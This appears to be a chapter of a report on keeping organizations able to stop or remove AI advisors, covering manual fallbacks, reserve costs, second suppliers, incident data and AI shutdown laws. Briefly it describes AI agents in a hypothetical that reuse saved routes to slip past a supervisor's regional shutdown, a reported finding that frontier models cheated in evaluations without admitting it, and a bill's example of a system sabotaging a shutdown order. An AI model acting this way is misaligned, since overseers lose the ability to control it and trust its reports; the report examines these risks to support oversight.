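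In March 2019, criminals encrypted files at the Norwegian aluminum company Norsk Hydro and demanded a ransom. The attack affected all 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Hydro refused to pay. Its staff switched many production lines to manual control and worked from paper, and retired workers came back to help at some plants.

This worked better at some plants than at others. Hydro's smelters kept running with more manual work than usual. A week after the attack, most of the division that shapes aluminum into finished parts was back at 70 to 80% of normal output, but its building products unit had almost stopped. Restoring the computer systems took months, and Hydro estimated that the attack cost it 550 to 650 million kroner, or about $70 million, in the first half of 2019.

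Both cases show that manual work can limit the damage while engineers repair the machines, provided that the equipment allows it and someone remembers how. The cases are famous partly because the companies coped, so they may give too hopeful a picture. Closing a breaker takes much less judgment than deciding which nurses can safely run a stroke ward. Hydro had not planned on help from its retired workers and could not have counted on it. The hospital group might find a few of its old planners this year, but probably not fifteen years from now.

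### Practice and rehearsed shutdowns

Practice works best if it covers the skills that people forget. In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls well, although they seldom flew by hand. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that were usually automated, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. The study was small, but it suggests that ward managers should practice deciding who works when rather than typing names into a spreadsheet.

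Suppose the group has 80 wards and a roster takes six hours to draw up by hand. Doing this once a quarter in every ward would take 1,920 hours a year, slightly more than one full-time job. Each manager would draw up only four rosters a year, which may not be enough practice. In Park and colleagues' simulation, people had to do about 40% of the work themselves to keep half their skill. Having a few people practice often may take fewer hours than having everyone practice occasionally.

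Rehearsing a shutdown tests whether the hospitals can run when the AI system's rosters, bed allocations and purchasing advice all stop on the same morning, which practising a single task such as drawing up a roster cannot do. The rehearsal can also reveal unknown connections, such as a supplier whose software still uses the AI system.

Netflix, the video company, built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to fix problems. Its engineers therefore have to design services that survive the loss of a server. Hospitals can't experiment so freely, but the group could start by using manual rosters in one ward for two or three weeks, long enough for staff to make several. The AI system could keep running, with only an auditor seeing its recommendations. If the manual rosters failed, the ward could go back to the system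 immediately. If they worked, the auditor could compare them with the system's recommendations and learn something about the quality of its advice.

A successful rehearsal goes out of date when the system changes. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) describes a hypothetical delivery service run by AI agents, whose supervisor can close a region by withholding new routes into it. The agents then learn to save and reuse old routes, so vehicles keep entering the closed region even though the supervisor's control still works as designed. Deliveries get faster and no agent breaks a rule, so the usual performance reports show nothing wrong.

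Han and Boyle suggest keeping a written record of what each control is meant to prevent, what service must continue while the control is in use, and which changes should trigger a new test. For the hospital group, these changes might include a major software update, a new supplier connected to the system, or the retirement of someone who knows how to plan by hand.

Under the paper's definition, a control is workable only if it keeps risk below a set ceiling and useful service above a set floor. A total shutdown meets any risk ceiling but fails any service floor above zero, so a fallback has to provide some of the service. The paper proposes a research program and reports no experiments, so how well such records would detect a lost control in practice remains unclear.

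### What a reserve is worth

Suppose the hospital group can keep a small team of planners in reserve for 1 a year, in the same units as before. With the team in place, removing the AI system would cost 10 instead of 40. Let q be the chance in any one year that the group needs to remove the system. The reserve saves 30 whenever that happens, so it pays for itself when

q × 30 > 1, or q > 1/30, which is about 3.3%.

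The group should therefore pay for the reserve if it expects to need to remove the system more often than once every thirty years. Years in which the supplier withdraws the system count too, since the reserve is just as useful then.

This calculation leaves out the reserve's effect on the removal threshold, which falls from 40% to 10% if the harm at stake is 100. Suppose the directors believe that serious harm is 25% likely. Without the reserve, they would keep the system and face an expected loss of 25. With it, they would remove the system at a cost of 10, which is 15 better. If the group had to remove the system in 2% of years and had such a suspicion in another 4%, the reserve would save an average of 1.2 a year, 0.6 from the necessary removals and 0.6 from the suspicions. It would be worth having even though 2% is below the break-even point.

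The calculation also assumes that the reserve team can do the work. If there is only a 60% chance that it can, and a failed attempt leaves the cost at 40, the break-even point rises to 1 / (0.6 × 30), or about 5.6%. Suppose regular drills cost another 0.2 a year and raise the chance of success to 90%. The break-even point then falls to 1.2 / (0.9 × 30), or about 4.4%, so the reserve is worthwhile at a lower level of risk even though it costs more.

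### Why organizations may spend too little

Even a good reserve will look like a waste in most years. If the chance of needing it is 5% a year, a reserve that costs 1 a year saves an average of 1.5 a year. But a finance director who stays for five years has a 77% chance of leaving before anyone needs it, so cutting it would probably make her record look better. The American agency that had to remake Fogbank made a similar choice when it stopped funding its pilot plant because other programs took priority.

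Some of the savings may also go to people outside the hospital group. Suppose 20 of the 30 saved would benefit patients whose operations the hospitals would otherwise cancel, and only 10 would benefit the group. If the directors count only the group's share, they will pay for the reserve only if the yearly chance of needing it is above 10%. They may also expect the government to rescue a hospital that cannot function, which would give them even less reason to pay.

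Rivals without a reserve have lower costs, which gives an organization a reason to cut its own. Organizations have used AI advisors for too short a time to measure q, how often they need to remove one, so anyone who wants to cut the reserve can choose an estimate below 3.3%. Some cuts are still reasonable. If removal would cost only 5 without a reserve, because staff still do much of the work themselves, paying 1 a year to reduce that cost would rarely make sense.

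### What a second supplier can and cannot do

A second supplier is often cheaper than a reserve of staff. It also protects against problems that affect only one company, such as a bankruptcy, a sharp price rise or a government order like the one that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The Pentagon's move away from Claude suggests that even a very large organization can change suppliers within months.

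However, a second supplier does not help if its model has the same fault. According to Perez, the UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every frontier model it tested had tried to cheat in evaluations, and that none reliably admitted it. A customer who left one supplier because its model cheated might therefore have the same problem with the next.

Suppose that each year, each supplier's system has a 4% chance of failing independently of the others, and there is a 1% chance of a fault that disables every system at once. The table shows the hospital group's chance of losing all its suppliers' systems in the same year.

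| Number of suppliers | Chance that all fail in a year |
|---|---|
| One | 5.0% |
| Two | 1.2% |
| Three | 1.0% |

The second supplier removes most of the risk. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared fault, so a third supplier removes almost none of it, and only a fallback that does not use AI can cover that fault. A second supplier may offer less protection if it runs on the same model or rents the same computers as the first. The group would have to ask about this before signing, and give the second supplier some real work so that staff know how to use its system.

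With two suppliers, the directors might decide that a reserve of planners is no longer worthwhile, since the 1.2% yearly chance of needing it is well below the 3.3% at which it pays for itself. But if a fault disabled every system, all the region's hospitals would need planners in the same week. If the shortage raised the cost of working without AI from 40 to 100, a reserve that kept it at 10 would save 90 and pay for itself at a yearly chance of 1.1%.

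### Independent information

These fallbacks are useful only if someone notices that the advisor is doing harm. Perez contrasts organizations that use AI with airlines, which do not build their aircraft but can challenge the manufacturer because they have their own engineers and flight data. Independent accident investigators provide a further check. A hospital cannot inspect the model it uses, and regulators are only beginning to learn how to evaluate one, so both rely on what the supplier tells them.

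The hospital group could still produce some evidence of its own by having staff make a random 5% of its purchases without seeing the AI system's advice. If the price of those goods also rises by 9% in a year, the market is probably the cause. If it rises by only 2%, the directors have good reason to suspect the advice. If the system normally saves 3% on purchases, making 5% of them without it adds only 0.15% to the total bill.

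The results should go straight to the directors, because they may learn little from a test of the AI system's advice if the system itself summarizes the results. Random tests are less suited to finding rare and dangerous errors, because a few hundred purchases or rosters may not include one. They are also hard to justify if working without the AI system would put patients at risk.

Perez proposes changes to European law that would help organizations gather and use such evidence. They would have access to the supplier's records of how it tested the system. They would report serious incidents to the authorities and the supplier at the same time, whereas the EU's AI Act requires them to inform the supplier first. If they had credible evidence that a system might need to be stopped, the authorities would have to evaluate it and explain their decision by a deadline.

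### Exit plans written before adoption

A customer has the most bargaining power before it signs a contract, when it can still easily choose another supplier. The hospital group could negotiate then for records in a format other systems can read, continued service for a period after it cancels, and a limit on price increases. It could also decide who may order removal, so that the directors do not discover in an emergency that only the regional health authority can end the contract.

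The plan should also cover switching the system back on. Han and Boyle suggest that people should need less evidence to impose a narrow emergency restriction than to lift it, and that different people should hold the two powers. A ward manager might be allowed to stop using bed recommendations immediately, while only the directors could restore them after an independent check. This makes it easier to act on weak evidence, but the hospitals need a fallback that can last until the check is finished.

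There is little direct evidence on how much an exit plan saves. The Pentagon's experience suggests that some preparation would have helped. After the order to remove Anthropic's products, contractors had to search their software for them. A list made when they installed the software would have saved much of that work, but it would not have sped up the security reviews. An exit plan also goes out of date if nobody tests it, as the hospital group's written procedures did.

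### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez used two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, to code the AI Incident Database. Both followed the same written instructions and recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system if anything did, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI played only an incidental part. He resolved disagreements using rules he had set before applying them to the full set, and decided the cases involving physical harm or highly autonomous systems himself.

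Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 241 involved a stop. Automatic cutoffs built into the system accounted for only 32 of these, and companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers were responsible for the other 209. Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle, but 972 incidents (80%) involved no stop. In 340 of these, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, the legal authority or the technology to stop it was missing, and 506 of those lacked the legal authority.

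The 80% figure includes cases in which an organization withdrew a system after the harm was over, because Perez counts a stop only if it interrupted the harm. For example, a California shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days after one ran into a small child in 2016, but Perez records no stop for that incident. The database also collects cases in which something went wrong, so a system that someone switched off in time is less likely to appear in it.

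The coding was uncertain too. In about 80% of cases, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only about 60%. Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The large share of legal gaps also depends on his decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. Someone who saw detection as the main obstacle would count many of those cases as technical gaps.

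The study did not record whether anyone kept a system because they could not work without it. Some of the 340 cases in which people failed to use an available stop might reflect dependence. In others, people might just not have acted, as with the escalator in Massachusetts.

### What the law requires

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies written specifically to govern AI. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system or service: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, a Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only three of these, from the EU, Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system while it is running. Among the other four, California's law makes a company revoke a customer's license if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as made by AI, but the system keeps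 running for everyone else.

Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and essential services. It requires suppliers to let the people overseeing such a system stop it with a button and overrule it by disregarding or reversing its output. Another article requires organizations to suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it poses certain serious risks.

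Article 14 does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. An AI system that only recommended what a hospital should buy would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 might never apply to it.

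Banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU already have stricter obligations under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 17, 2025. If a firm relies on an outside technology supplier for a critical or important function, it must have an exit strategy that lets it leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming the service its clients receive. It must identify alternatives, write a plan for moving the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house, and test and review that plan. The contract must also provide for a transition period during which the supplier continues the service.

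DORA does not mention AI advisors specifically, but these rules should apply to one that a bank rents from an outside company for critical work. They come closest to a legal requirement to keep removal practical. They also cover cases where the advisor works well but its supplier fails, which a stop button cannot help with.

In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

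The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. An incident would count as serious if, for example, a system sabotages an order to shut it down, or does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

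Such an order could leave the system's users without a substitute. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this raises concerns about business continuity. The bill would require the AI company to tell its users about the order and how it might affect them, but would not require the users to prepare. The Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require AI companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version, but could decide against any such requirement.

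### Whether any rule requires work to continue after the stop

None of the forty documents requires an organization to be able to do its work without AI. Perez found the same of American rules on emergency planning for health data, electricity and banking. The AI Act says only that systems may be made more robust through backups. DORA, which was not among the forty because it is not specifically about AI, has no such requirement either. A bank could probably satisfy DORA by planning to move from one AI supplier to another, even if both models had the same fault and nobody on the staff could do the work.

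Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep essential services going when an AI system stops. They could perform below their normal level, but each industry would have to meet its own minimum, such as deciding which patients need treatment first, authorizing payments or keeping the water running. The government agency that can order a shutdown would need a similar plan, in case it depended on the system it wanted to stop.

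He would also limit the damage an AI system can do before anyone stops it. For some actions, the law could require a delay during which a person can intervene, such as holding a large payment before it becomes final or keeping deleted files recoverable. Organizations would keep copies of essential records where the AI system could not change them, and test whether they could restore the records. The hospital group could make weekly copies of the staff lists, patient records and supply contracts that its planners would need in order to take over.

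A duty of this kind would cost money every year and might prevent harm only once in a generation. But it would solve part of the competition problem, because rival hospitals would all have to pay for a fallback. A small clinic that could send its patients elsewhere might reasonably be exempt. Inspectors would have to watch staff run a ward without the AI system, because a hospital could write a plan for much less than it costs to keep six people who can carry it out.
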